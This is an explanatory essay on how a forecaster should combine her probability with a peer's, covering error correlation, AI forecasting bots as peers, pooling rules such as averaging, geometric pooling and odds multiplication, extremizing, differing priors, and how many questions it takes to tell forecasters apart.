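This instability helps explain why the Bates and Granger weights have a poor record in practice. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reach much the same view in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research. In the M4 forecasting competition, which covered many time series, an equal-weight average came third on the yearly series. More data should make the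 estimated weights steadier, but only if the forecasters' errors keep behaving as they did before, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out. Otherwise, a shorter history may be better.

This is a good reason for Ada to stick to an even split with a peer whose record matches hers, unless she has strong evidence for something else. She can still use the formula to see when an even split is risky, as it is with Cora.

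Measuring r is also hard for yes-or-no events, because researchers can't observe the best available forecast. Instead, they usually measure each forecaster's error against the outcome, 0 or 1, and correlate those errors. But sharing an outcome can make these errors correlated even when the forecasters reason differently. If an event with a true chance of 20% happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction. Two people who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors. More realistically, if two forecasters each have a Brier score of 0.15 on questions where the best available forecast would score 0.10, their errors against outcomes will have a correlation of about 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, even if their departures from the best forecast are independent.

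So published correlations can't be used as the r in the formula without correcting for this. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites work by Mannes, Soll and Larrick for a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. That would put most pairs of people close to Ada and Ben. But the range is lower than one would expect between skilled forecasters scored against yes-or-no outcomes, and it may come from a different kind of estimate. It is safer to treat the range as a sign that people's errors overlap only partly than as a value for any two forecasters.

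We have reasons to expect more overlap between serious forecasters. Wang and colleagues say that two forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, where their errors would cancel, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. Ada and Ben may read reports from the same three journalists. If those journalists underrate the risk of fighting in every conflict they cover, Ada's base rates and Ben's causal story could both produce forecasts that are too low, and averaging them would not remove the shared bias. If the bias were constant, the correlation between their errors wouldn't reveal it, since correlation measures only how errors vary around their averages.

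Different reasoning doesn't guarantee different errors. Ben might start from Ada's base rate and add a story afterwards. His forecasts would then depend on her list more than his explanations suggest. Cora might use such an unusual list that her errors have little to do with Ada's. How two people reason is a clue to whether they'll make the same mistakes, but their errors on a long set of questions that both have answered are better evidence.

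### AI systems as forecasting peers

AI forecasting systems are a recent example of peers with scored records and unfamiliar reasoning. Most are built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and many search the news before giving a probability.

Bots' forecasting records have improved quickly. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Their average was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap has a p-value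 of 0.935, so chance alone would very often produce a gap that big. But that p-value also implies a standard error of about three points, so a real difference of five points in either direction wouldn't be surprising. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the summer leaderboard.

Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

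Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to reading ForecastBench this way some months before the July claim. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, so people and machines have answered different questions. It adds that many of the questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps most, and that new systems enter every two weeks, so one of them will eventually look good by luck. The company has an obvious interest, but these are fair points about what makes two records comparable. The Metaculus contests avoid the first problem because both teams answer the same questions.

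It is less clear how differently AI forecasting systems reason. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, says they can now reason through a question like a skilled human forecaster. Hindustan Times likewise describes them as reading news and interpreting data much as people do, only faster and more widely. Some builders try to make their systems different. Mantic, a British company whose system beat every human in the summer Cup, gives that system specialist datasets that the big AI companies can't easily get.

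Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, thinks its system also gained by avoiding a herd mentality. His example in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) is Colombia's presidential election, in which Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance when the consensus was about 30%, and he won. That result favours Mantic's forecast over the consensus by a likelihood ratio of only four to three, and Shevlane chose the example himself while announcing new funding. A better test is whether the systems' errors are correlated with each other's and with people's.

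Spiro put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. All three also tended to overestimate the probability of "yes". Spiro concludes that the three are effectively one oracle with some noise.

Part of this correlation must come from the shared outcomes. The human crowd on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If we treat the crowd's forecast as the best available, a rough correction lowers the correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5. That would still be a lot of overlap for systems from rival companies, and averaging two of them would leave 75% of the variance. But the models were old and couldn't search the news, so some of the overlap may have been ignorance of recent events.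 They may also have known some of the answers, since some questions had resolved as early as 2019, though Spiro found the same pattern after removing the 27% of questions that looked most suspicious.

Better models won't necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice tests and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so more often if both models were accurate, or if they came from the same developer. (These weren't forecasts, but the measure has the advantage that two models don't count as alike merely because both were right.)

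In the summer contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. This isn't direct evidence that the bots' errors were correlated, because weak members would lower a team's score even if their errors were independent. But it is consistent with the calculation for Cora, in which a less accurate peer with the same faults can make an average worse.

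Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that GPT-5's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.96 with people's on ForecastBench. The correlation was only 0.22 when the task was to predict effect sizes in 43 social science experiments.

The first figure deserves little trust. The human forecasts in that comparison have a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from answering 50% to everything, and GPT-5's error is nearly as large. ForecastBench's human forecasters aren't that bad, so something about the data or the scoring may be pushing both sets of errors in the same direction. The second figure is more useful because luck plays a much smaller part in a measured effect than in an all-or-nothing outcome. It suggests that GPT-5 was more like Ben than Cora, at least on that task. GPT-5 was also less accurate than the people, so they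 had little to gain from it.

Byun and Wilder also asked GPT-5 to reason differently, for instance by taking a contrarian view or correcting the errors people would make. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation. With the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments, the correlation fell to −0.34 and GPT-5's own error grew by about a quarter. Combining these forecasts with people's gave an error about 6% lower than that of the best forecast based on people alone.

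They focus on negative correlations because they want a guarantee. They prove that when a decision maker knows only that an AI system is better than useless, some use of it is certain to help on average if its errors are negatively correlated or uncorrelated with the decision maker's own. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the system is accurate enough, and the decision maker inaccurate enough, to make up for the overlap. Ada doesn't need a guarantee, because she can reasonably listen to a peer who will probably improve her forecasts. With a long scored record, she also knows much more about the peer's accuracy than their decision maker knows about the AI system's.

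Spiro offers another hint that AI and human errors overlap. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the models tended to overrate the chance of "yes" most in the same subjects as the Metaculus crowd did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro attributes this to the models learning people's biases from their training text. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on only five subject categories. It fell to −0.28 for questions that resolved later, though that change could easily be due to chance.

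An AI system can agree with people simply because it has seen and copied their forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that human forecasts may be in a model's training data or turn up in its searches. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes an extreme case from the benchmark's managers. When GPT-4.5 had market forecasts in its prompt, its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

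People may copy AI systems too. Spiro looked for signs of copying in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no clear evidence that the crowd had moved toward the models' answers beyond its general movement toward the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so the result doesn't rule out copying.

Ada needs to know whether a forecast was copied, because copied forecasts can have an excellent record. A prediction market might put the chance of the ceasefire collapsing at 45%, and an AI system might give the same figure. If the system had seen the market price, and Ada has already taken the market into account, the system's figure gives her little or no reason to change her own forecast again.

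## What number should a forecaster end with?

Averaging Ada's 20% and Ben's 60% gives 40%, and averaging their log-odds gives 38%. Which of these she picks matters much less than whether she should average at all. The calculations so far treated both forecasts as noisy estimates of one best number, and errors of that kind partly cancel in an average. But Ben may have reached 60% because he has evidence that Ada lacks, in which case averaging gives that evidence too little weight. The right answer can be well below 20% or well above 60%, depending on what each of them knows and what probability each started from.

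A pooling rule is a formula that combines several probabilities for one event into a single probability. There are dozens, but most of the debate is about three: averaging the probabilities, averaging the log-odds, and multiplying the odds.

### Averaging the probabilities

The plain average, or linear pool, is exactly right when each forecast describes one of two equally likely situations. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of "yes" is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 55%.

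Ada and Ben would be in this position if they agreed that the right forecast depends only on who commands the fighters. If the old general is still in charge, the truce resembles the ones on Ada's list and has a 20% chance of collapsing. If his deputy has taken over, Ben's model applies and the chance is 60%. If they have no idea which man is in charge, they should both say 40%. If they think the general is 70% likely to be in charge, they should say 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 32%.

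A forecaster can treat "Ada's method is right" and "Ben's method is right" as the two situations only if Ada's 20% means "20% if my method is right". If she has already allowed for the chance that causal models are better, her 20% is itself an average, and averaging it with Ben's number counts that chance twice.

This may be why theorists disagree about linear pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think it can be justified as a fair procedure for a group, but not as a way of reflecting the evidence. Tammet and his colleagues give a case where it reflects the evidence perfectly, but the numbers being pooled are answers to two conditional questions rather than two people's final opinions on the same question.

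Averaging final opinions can also give different answers depending on when a forecaster meets each peer. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes someone at 30% who meets one peer at 50% and another at 80%. If she moves halfway to each peer's number as she meets them, she ends at 60% if she meets the 50% peer first and 52.5% if she meets the 80% peer first. If she meets both together and averages all three numbers, she gets 53.3%. She could avoid this by keeping count of everyone she has consulted, but few people do.

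### Averaging the log-odds

The geometric pool averages log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. For Ada and Ben, that gives odds of √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, or a probability of 38%.

The geometric pool's main advantage appears when news arrives. Suppose everyone learns of a border skirmish that is three times as likely before a collapse as before a quiet year. If Ada and Ben have already averaged their forecasts to 40%, tripling the odds takes them to 67%. If they hear the news first, Ada goes from 20% to 43% and Ben from 60% to 82%, and the average is 62%. The result depends on whether they average before or after hearing the news, whereas the geometric pool gives 65% in either order. Dietrich and List call this property external Bayesianity, and point out that without it someone could manipulate a group by choosing when to release information.

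They recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information and differs only in how to interpret it. Neither forecaster then has information the other lacks, so if both say 60%, the answer should be 60%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes the result as an average of the experts' evidence. Tammet and his colleagues show how averaging evidence differs from adding it up, using the example of a system that fails 12 of 20 tasks in one test run and 18 of 20 in another. Geometric pooling of the two opinions about the failure rate gives the opinion you would form after seeing 15 failures in 20. Multiplying them gives the opinion you would form after 30 in 40, which has the same centre but is more confident. Multiplying is appropriate if the two runs used different tasks. If some tasks may have appeared in both runs, averaging avoids counting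 them twice.

After a long conversation in which Ada and Ben have told each other everything, they are close to the case Dietrich and List have in mind, and 38% is a sensible number to end with.

### Multiplying the odds

Now suppose they haven't talked. Both began at 10%, roughly the share of all ceasefires that collapse within a year. Ada then drew up her list of comparable truces and raised her estimate to 20%. Ben learned that the fighters hadn't been paid since spring and raised his to 60%.

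Ada and Ben have each found a reason to think this truce is shakier than most, so Ada should count both. The starting probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. Ada's list raised the odds to 1:4, multiplying them by 2.25. If Ben is well calibrated, his news raised them from 1:9 to 3:2, multiplying them by 13.5. Applying both factors to the starting odds gives 1/9 × 2.25 × 13.5 = 3.375, or a probability of 77%.

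Multiplying Ada's odds by Ben's would count the starting odds twice, since both forecasts already contain them, so the rule divides them out once:

combined odds = (Ada's odds × Ben's odds) / starting odds

The result for the same two forecasts changes drastically with the starting probability.

| Shared starting probability | Ada's evidence multiplies the odds by | Ben's evidence multiplies the odds by | Combined probability |
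|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 13.5 | 77% |
| 20% | 1 | 6 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.58 | 3.5 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 70% | 0.11 | 0.64 | 14% |

The answer falls between the two forecasts when one person's evidence raised the probability and the other's lowered it. When both moved the same way from the start, the answer lies beyond whichever of them moved further. Meeting in the middle therefore can't be the general rule, although it can be right in particular cases. (The formula gives 38%, the same as the geometric pool, if they happened to start at 38%.)

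The 20% row may be the most relevant to Ada. If her 20% is just the base rate, and Ben started from the same base rate before he looked at the fighters' pay, she has nothing to add to what he knows and should adopt his 60%. Easwaran and colleagues describe a case like this, in which two people agree on a number, and then one collects more evidence while the other stays at home. The one who stayed at home should accept the other's new number.

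They call multiplication without the division "Upco", and they call a result beyond both forecasts "synergy". In their simplest example of synergy, you and a friend watch a horse race, and each of you is 80% sure that Horse A won. After you share your forecasts, you should both be more than 80% sure. If you started at 50% and your errors are independent, the formula gives 94%. No average with positive weights can go beyond both forecasts. Dietrich and List make the same point about a climate panel whose members all reach 90% from a much lower start on separate evidence. The panel as a whole should be above 90% because it has more evidence than any one member.

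Ada can work out how strong Ben's evidence is from his number, his starting point and his calibration, without hearing what the evidence was. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) treats multiplication as a way of adding someone else's evidence to your own without seeing it, and argues that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts.

But the 77% depends on the strong assumption that the two pieces of evidence are independent once you know the outcome. Among truces that will collapse, a bad sign on Ada's list must not make Ben more likely to hear of unpaid fighters, and the same must hold among truces that will last. Ada's comparable truces might be comparable because the fighters in those wars also went unpaid. If so, she and Ben are relying on the same fact, and multiplying counts it twice.

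Multiplication can also overshoot when nobody could know the outcome for certain. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people draw a coin from an urn that holds only fair coins and coins that land heads two times in three. Both put heads at 60%, and multiplying gives 69%, which is higher than the chance of heads for any coin in the urn. They should apply the rule to the question their evidence is about, which is whether they drew a biased coin. Both are 60% sure that they did, multiplying raises that to 69%, and the probability of heads comes to about 62%. (The paper gives 63%, but its own inputs work out at 61.5%.)

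Something similar is probably true of ceasefires. Suppose 5% of sturdy truces collapse within a year, and 65% of fragile ones do. A starting probability of 10% then implies that one truce in twelve is fragile. Ada's forecast of 20% implies that she is 25% sure this one is fragile, and Ben's 60% implies that he is 92% sure. Combining their evidence makes them 98% sure, which puts the probability of a collapse at 64%. That is still above both forecasts, but well below 77%.

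If Ada and Ben have enough past questions on which she said about 20% and he said about 60%, they can check all of this by counting how many of those events happened. If about 77% did, that would mean they usually have separate evidence pointing the same way, and that Ben has been far more accurate than Ada on these questions, whatever their overall scores. If about 40% did, the plain average would have been about right.

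### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and his colleagues measured how much a forecaster loses by choosing a poor rule. They simulated several "worlds", each with its own way of generating a yes-or-no outcome and two reports about it, so that they knew the correct combined probability in every round. They applied each rule to the same reports over 100,000 rounds.

They scored the rules by betting. In each round the forecaster splits all her money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability. The bets are at even odds, so she doubles whatever she put on the winning side and loses the rest. A rule's score is the average growth of her money in bits per round, where one bit is a doubling. This is a form of the logarithmic score. The table shows how far three of the rules fell short of the best possible growth in three of the worlds.

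| How the reports arise | Average | Geometric | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each report describes one of two possible situations | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Each report rests on separate evidence, from a start of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Separate evidence, but each source doubles its log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Small differences in growth rate compound. In the world with separate evidence, the money of a forecaster who averages grows at 0.326 bits a round when 0.415 was possible, so after 100 rounds she has about 1/478 of what she could have had.

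Multiplying when she should average is the worse mistake for a forecaster. If the reports describe alternative situations, multiplying loses money, and she would have done better to say 50% every time. If she averages when she should multiply, she still makes money, but more slowly. The geometric pool has the smallest worst loss across these three worlds, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which world she is in. The guarantee is weak, though, because the researchers invented the worlds and knew all their settings. They measured what a mistake costs but didn't study how a forecaster could find out which world she is in.

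They also tried a starting probability of 30% and multiplied the odds without dividing out the starting odds. This lost 0.056 bits a round out of a possible 0.358. The mistake is easy to make because the division has no effect when the starting probability is 50%, the case most people learn first.

Scoring forecasts only on whether they fall on the correct side of 50% would miss most of these losses. The average, the geometric pool and plain multiplication always fall on the same side, because each exceeds 50% exactly when the two forecasts add up to more than 100%. At other thresholds they can lead to different decisions. An aid agency that will evacuate its staff if the chance of a collapse is above one in three would leave at the average's 40% or the geometric pool's 38%, but stay at the 27% from multiplication. Tammet and colleagues looked at a precaution that costs a fifth of the loss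 it prevents. In the world with separate evidence, averaging instead of multiplying raised the avoidable cost per round from 0.165 to 0.182 of that loss.

### Extremizing

Forecasters who pool many opinions often average them and then push the result away from 50%, which they call extremizing. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by some factor above one. Ada and Ben's average is −0.49, or 38%. A factor of 1.2 moves the forecast to 36%, and a factor of 2 moves it to 27%.

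The reason to do this is that averages of well-calibrated forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. When the two spectators at the horse race both say 80%, the average is 80% but the correct probability is 94%. When one says 80% and the other 20%, the average of 50% is correct. So the average is sometimes too close to 50%, but never too far from it. Ranjan and Gneiting proved a general version of this in 2010. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) has a similar result for forecasts that give a range of values, which tend to become more spread out when averaged.

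According to Tammet and colleagues, two studies from 2014, one led by Jonathan Baron and the other by Ville Satopää, found that extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. That makes sense if entrants mostly work alone and each knows a few things the others don't.

How far to push depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In the simulations, the right factor for two calibrated reports was 2 when the evidence was entirely separate and 1 (no push) when both reports rested on the same observation. It was 4 when the evidence was separate but both forecasters reported half the log-odds they should have. When each report combined one shared observation with one private one, the best factor was only 1.2, and even that left a loss of 0.044 bits a round. No fixed factor can fully correct for partial overlap, because the right correction depends on what each person saw in that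 round.

So Ada and Ben have little reason to extremize once they have compared notes, and still less if both tend to be overconfident.

There is a second catch, and I think it is the more important one for rare events.

Forecasters usually extremize an average by pushing it away from 50%, which makes sense only if they started at 50%. If Ada and Ben started at 10%, they should push their average up, away from 10%, but the usual method pushes it down. Pushing away from 10% gives 46% with a factor of 1.2 and 77% with a factor of 2, compared with 36% and 27% under the usual method.

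### Can rational forecasters agree to disagree?

The multiplication so far assumed that Ada and Ben started from the same probability. Aumann's agreement theorem, which made Cora's 60% puzzling, also relies on a shared starting point. If two people update by Bayes' rule from the same prior (the probabilities they would hold before any evidence), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen completely different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

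To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ada is at 20% and Ben at 60%. Ada's private information sorts the states of the world that this common knowledge leaves open into groups, and she knows which group she is in. Her probability of a collapse must be 20% in every group, or else her 20% wouldn't be common knowledge. Under the shared prior, the probability of a collapse given only what is common knowledge is an average of her probabilities across the groups, so it is also 20%. The same argument with Ben's groups makes it 60%, which is a contradiction because the probability can't be both.

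Two people who satisfy the theorem's conditions and have separate evidence would end up at one of the figures in the table above, which may be outside the range they began with, so the theorem doesn't imply that they should meet in the middle. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart also assume a common prior and derive conditions under which the geometric pool matches a fully Bayesian observer's conclusion, but they describe those conditions as restrictive.

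Ada and Ben probably don't satisfy Aumann's conditions, which include a shared prior. If they shared a prior, they would agree on how much any piece of evidence counts. But Ada thinks unpaid fighters are only slightly more common before a collapse than at other times, while Ben thinks they are much more common. Two people who differ in this way can tell each other everything they know, update perfectly, and still disagree.

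Suppose Ben would have said one in three before he looked into this truce, because he thinks truces in general are more likely to fail than Ada's list suggests. The news about pay tripled his odds and took him to 60%. Easwaran and colleagues use the example of an over-optimistic basketball fan to show how to treat a peer like this. Their method takes the number he would have given anyway as neutral and counts only his departure from it as evidence. Ada should therefore triple her own odds, which takes her from 20% to 43%. If Ada's 20% is only her starting point, it gives Ben no new evidence, so he stays at 60%. They have now shared all their evidence, and the remaining gap comes entirely from their different starting points.

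### Where priors come from

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that people usually may not let a disagreement rest on different priors. He asked what a rational person should believe about how she came to have her prior. Ada could have had a different one. Perhaps a lottery for university places put her in a statistics course and Ben in a military history course, and each adopted their teachers' outlook.

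Hanson requires a person's prior to fit her beliefs about where it came from. To keep hers, Ada has to think that its source was sensitive to how fragile truces really are, so that she would have ended up with a different prior only if truces had been different. She also has to think that Ben's prior adds no such information to what is already in hers. She can't believe this if a lottery decided which of them got which outlook. So two people can both be rational in keeping different priors only if they disagree about where those priors came from.

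Ben's equal record would still count against Ada if she rejected Hanson's requirement, as a permissivist could, and said that a prior doesn't have to be consistent with any earlier belief. It counted against her in the same way when she appealed to her own standards.

Hanson's argument implies that the remaining gap needs a justification, but not what number Ada should adopt. If she sees no difference in how reliable the two origins are, the natural step is to average the starting points and keep all the evidence. The geometric mean of 20% and one in three is 26%, and tripling those odds gives 51%. Averaging the original forecasts gave 38%, which was too low because it halved the effect of Ben's news as well as that of his starting point.

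The origin of an opinion matters for groups too. Suppose a circle of conflict analysts is known for thinking truces like this one are fragile. If they started with ordinary opinions and changed their minds after research, Ada should move further toward them than she would if she knew only what they think now. If they always thought so, and perhaps became friends because of it, she should move less and stay closer to everyone else's view.

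An example shows how large the difference can be. Half of all analysts start with a 20% probability that the truce will collapse, and half start with 60%. Each then does some research. If the truce is going to collapse, each analyst has a 60% chance of finding evidence that multiplies the odds of collapse by six, a 10% chance of finding equally strong evidence against it, and a 30% chance of finding nothing useful. If the truce is going to hold, the first two chances are swapped. One analyst now says 60%. She either started at 20% and found strong evidence of collapse, or started at 60% and found nothing useful.

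A stranger can't tell whether the analyst's research moved her from 20% to 60% or she was at 60% all along. By Bayes' rule, her report should multiply his odds by 2.25, which would take him from 20% to 36%. Ada was also at 20%, but she has known the analyst for years. If Ada remembers the analyst being at 20% before the research, she should go to 60%, and if she remembers the analyst being at 60% all along, she should stay at 20%. Ada can do this without assuming that her own prior is better than anyone else's, because she is using information about the analyst that the stranger doesn't have.

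This reasoning is easy to abuse. Members of nearly every movement believe they came to their opinions by learning, and that outsiders haven't looked at the arguments. Outsiders who know the analysts are worried but aren't worried themselves are also evidence. If the analysts published their findings years ago and other well-informed people weren't persuaded, Ada can't explain the disagreement by saying the findings are hard to come by. An old forecast with a date on it is much better evidence of where someone started than their account of how they changed their mind.

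### What to ask before choosing a rule

Before she calculates anything, Ada should ask Ben what he would have said about this truce before he looked into it, and what moved him from there to 60%. She should ask for his independent view, meaning the probability he reached before giving weight to what other people think. Otherwise, if he has already adjusted toward a prediction market or something Ada said last week, she would count that opinion twice.

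If he names evidence that she didn't have, she should add it to her own and not average it away. If he names something that she had already taken into account, it gives her no reason to move again. They may also agree on a fact and disagree about how much it matters. Ben thinks the unpaid wages triple the odds, and Ada, now that she has heard about them, would say they multiply the odds by 1.5. They are now interpreting the same evidence differently, as in Dietrich and List's case for geometric pooling, so with equal records they should settle on the geometric mean of the two factors, about 2.1. Any difference in their starting points that neither can justify should be split in the same way. With starts of 20% and one in three, that gives 43%. (All of this gives their judgements equal weight, and a difference in accuracy or a strong correlation between their errors would change the weights.)

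Ada can ask Cora the same questions, and the answers should be easier to use because Cora also starts from base rates. If Cora's starting point was also about 20%, something must have multiplied her odds by six. If it was a report Ada hasn't seen, and the report checks out, Ada should move most or all of the way to 60%. If Cora only left the truces with foreign monitors off her list, she has no new evidence about this truce, and they need to decide which list is the better comparison.

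Sometimes a peer can't say what probability he started from. Ada can then try several starting points and see how much the answer changes. For her and Ben, it rises from 27% to 77% as the starting point falls from 50% to 10%, a range too wide to be much use. In that case 38% is a tolerable fallback, but she should treat it as tentative, because one more conversation with Ben could change it a lot.

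## How much does an equal track record prove?

Ada has been treating Ben as her equal because their Brier scores match. But two people with very different amounts of knowledge can get the same score, and sometimes one of them has been lucky.

Suppose Finn answers 50% to every question. His Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. Eve always says 90% or 10%, and the outcome she favours happens 70% of the time. Her score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as Finn's. Finn's forecasts contain no information about the questions, while Eve knows quite a lot but is far too confident. Anyone who noticed her overconfidence could read her 90% as 70% and her 10% as 30%, which would improve the score to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

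Eve would do just as well by averaging her 90% with Finn's 50%, which gives 70%. But his forecast helps only by pulling hers toward 50%. Once she has corrected her own overconfidence, she should ignore him, because moving any further toward 50% would make her forecasts worse.

### Calibration and resolution

Statisticians can separate what Eve knows from how badly she reports it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the classic way of splitting the Brier score:

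Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + miscalibration

Here f is the share of all the events that happened. The other two terms use bins like van Gelder's. Resolution is the average squared gap between f and the frequency of events in each bin. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the forecasts themselves. (The usual name for the last term is "reliability", which is confusing because a bigger number means less reliable forecasts.)

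If half the events happened, f(1 − f) is 0.25 for both Finn and Eve. Finn's other two terms are zero. The events Eve put at 90% happened 70% of the time and those she put at 10% happened 30% of the time, so her resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Her miscalibration is also 0.04, so the two cancel and her score equals Finn's.

Ada should therefore split Ben's score into calibration and resolution. If he has higher resolution and worse calibration than she does, his forecasts may be more useful than hers once she corrects for the miscalibration. She would need a lot of his forecasts to make that correction well. Suppose he has said about 60% on thirty occasions, and the event happened on 18 of them. The standard error of that frequency is about 9 percentage points, so Ada can't rule out that the events he puts at 60% happen 45% or 75% of the time.

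### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) split forecasting skill differently, into the three components named in the title. They explain these with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

If a fair coin is tossed twice, someone who knows nothing else should say there is a 25% chance that both tosses land heads. Someone who has seen the first toss has partial information, and should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before any toss, which is bias. Another forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, so he says 50% or 0% depending on an irrelevant result, which is noise.

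Now suppose a woman sees two tosses, only one of which counts, but treats both as if they counted. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Her Brier score is 0.25, the same as that of the man who saw only the unrelated toss, even though she has information about the outcome and he has none.

In the full model, a hidden quantity Z adds up every signal that bears on the event, and the event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster works from her own reading of the signals, R. With Z scaled to have a variance of 1, the components are

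bias = mean of R − mean of Z

information = covariance of R and Z

noise = variance of R − covariance of R and Z

Information is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. Noise is anything that moves the forecaster's opinion but is unrelated to the outcome. Most overconfidence counts as noise here, because noise pushes forecasts too far from the base rate.

Satopää and his colleagues applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, and worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The table compares superforecasters with untrained people who worked alone, across 140 questions.

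| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Bias (above 0 means expecting too much change) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |

Lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third, and better information for the rest. A short course in probability helped people working alone almost entirely by making their forecasts less noisy, although its designers meant it to reduce bias. The best forecasters in the tournament therefore seem to have benefited more from consistency than from better information.

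The model gives one set of values to a whole group, so Ada can't use it to learn whether Ben in particular is noisier than she is. Its estimate of noise is also partly what is left over after the other factors, so it could include systematic errors that the model omits. The researchers tried to rule this out with simulated data but admit that they can't do so completely.

What Ada gains from Ben still depends on the mix of information, noise and bias behind his score. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. If Ben has better information than Ada but more noise, averaging their forecasts will remove some of the noise, but not any bias they share.

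AI forecasters can also reach better scores by different routes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules as the reward. Training on the Brier score increased information the most but reduced noise little, while training on a logarithmic score reduced noise by a comparatively large amount.

### How many questions does it take?

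Luck makes small differences in skill very hard to see. Suppose Ada says a and Ben says b, and the outcome o is 1 or 0. The difference between their squared errors is

(a − o)² − (b − o)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2o)

Because the outcome is unpredictable, this difference has a standard deviation of at most |a − b|. If Ada's and Ben's forecasts are typically 20 points apart, the standard deviation is at most about 0.2 per question.

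Take 0.2 as the figure, and suppose Ada's true long-run score is better than Ben's by 0.02. After N shared questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√N. At 400 questions it is 0.01, so the gap is two standard errors. Even then, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the gap about half the time, because bad luck will often make the observed difference smaller than the true one. To catch it 80% of the time, Ada would need

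N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 780 questions

A gap of 0.02 isn't trivial, either. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous 2019) shows that a forecaster's expected score is her average squared error in estimating the true probabilities, plus an unavoidable amount that is the same for everyone. That gap could mean that Ada is typically off by 10 percentage points and Ben by 17.

If two forecasters tie on only 100 shared questions, the true difference in their scores could still be anywhere within about 0.04 on either side of zero. If Ada is typically off by 10 points, Ben could be off by anything from 0 to 22. Giving both forecasts equal weight may still be Ada's best option, but only because she can't tell who is better, which is a much weaker reason than knowing they are equally good.

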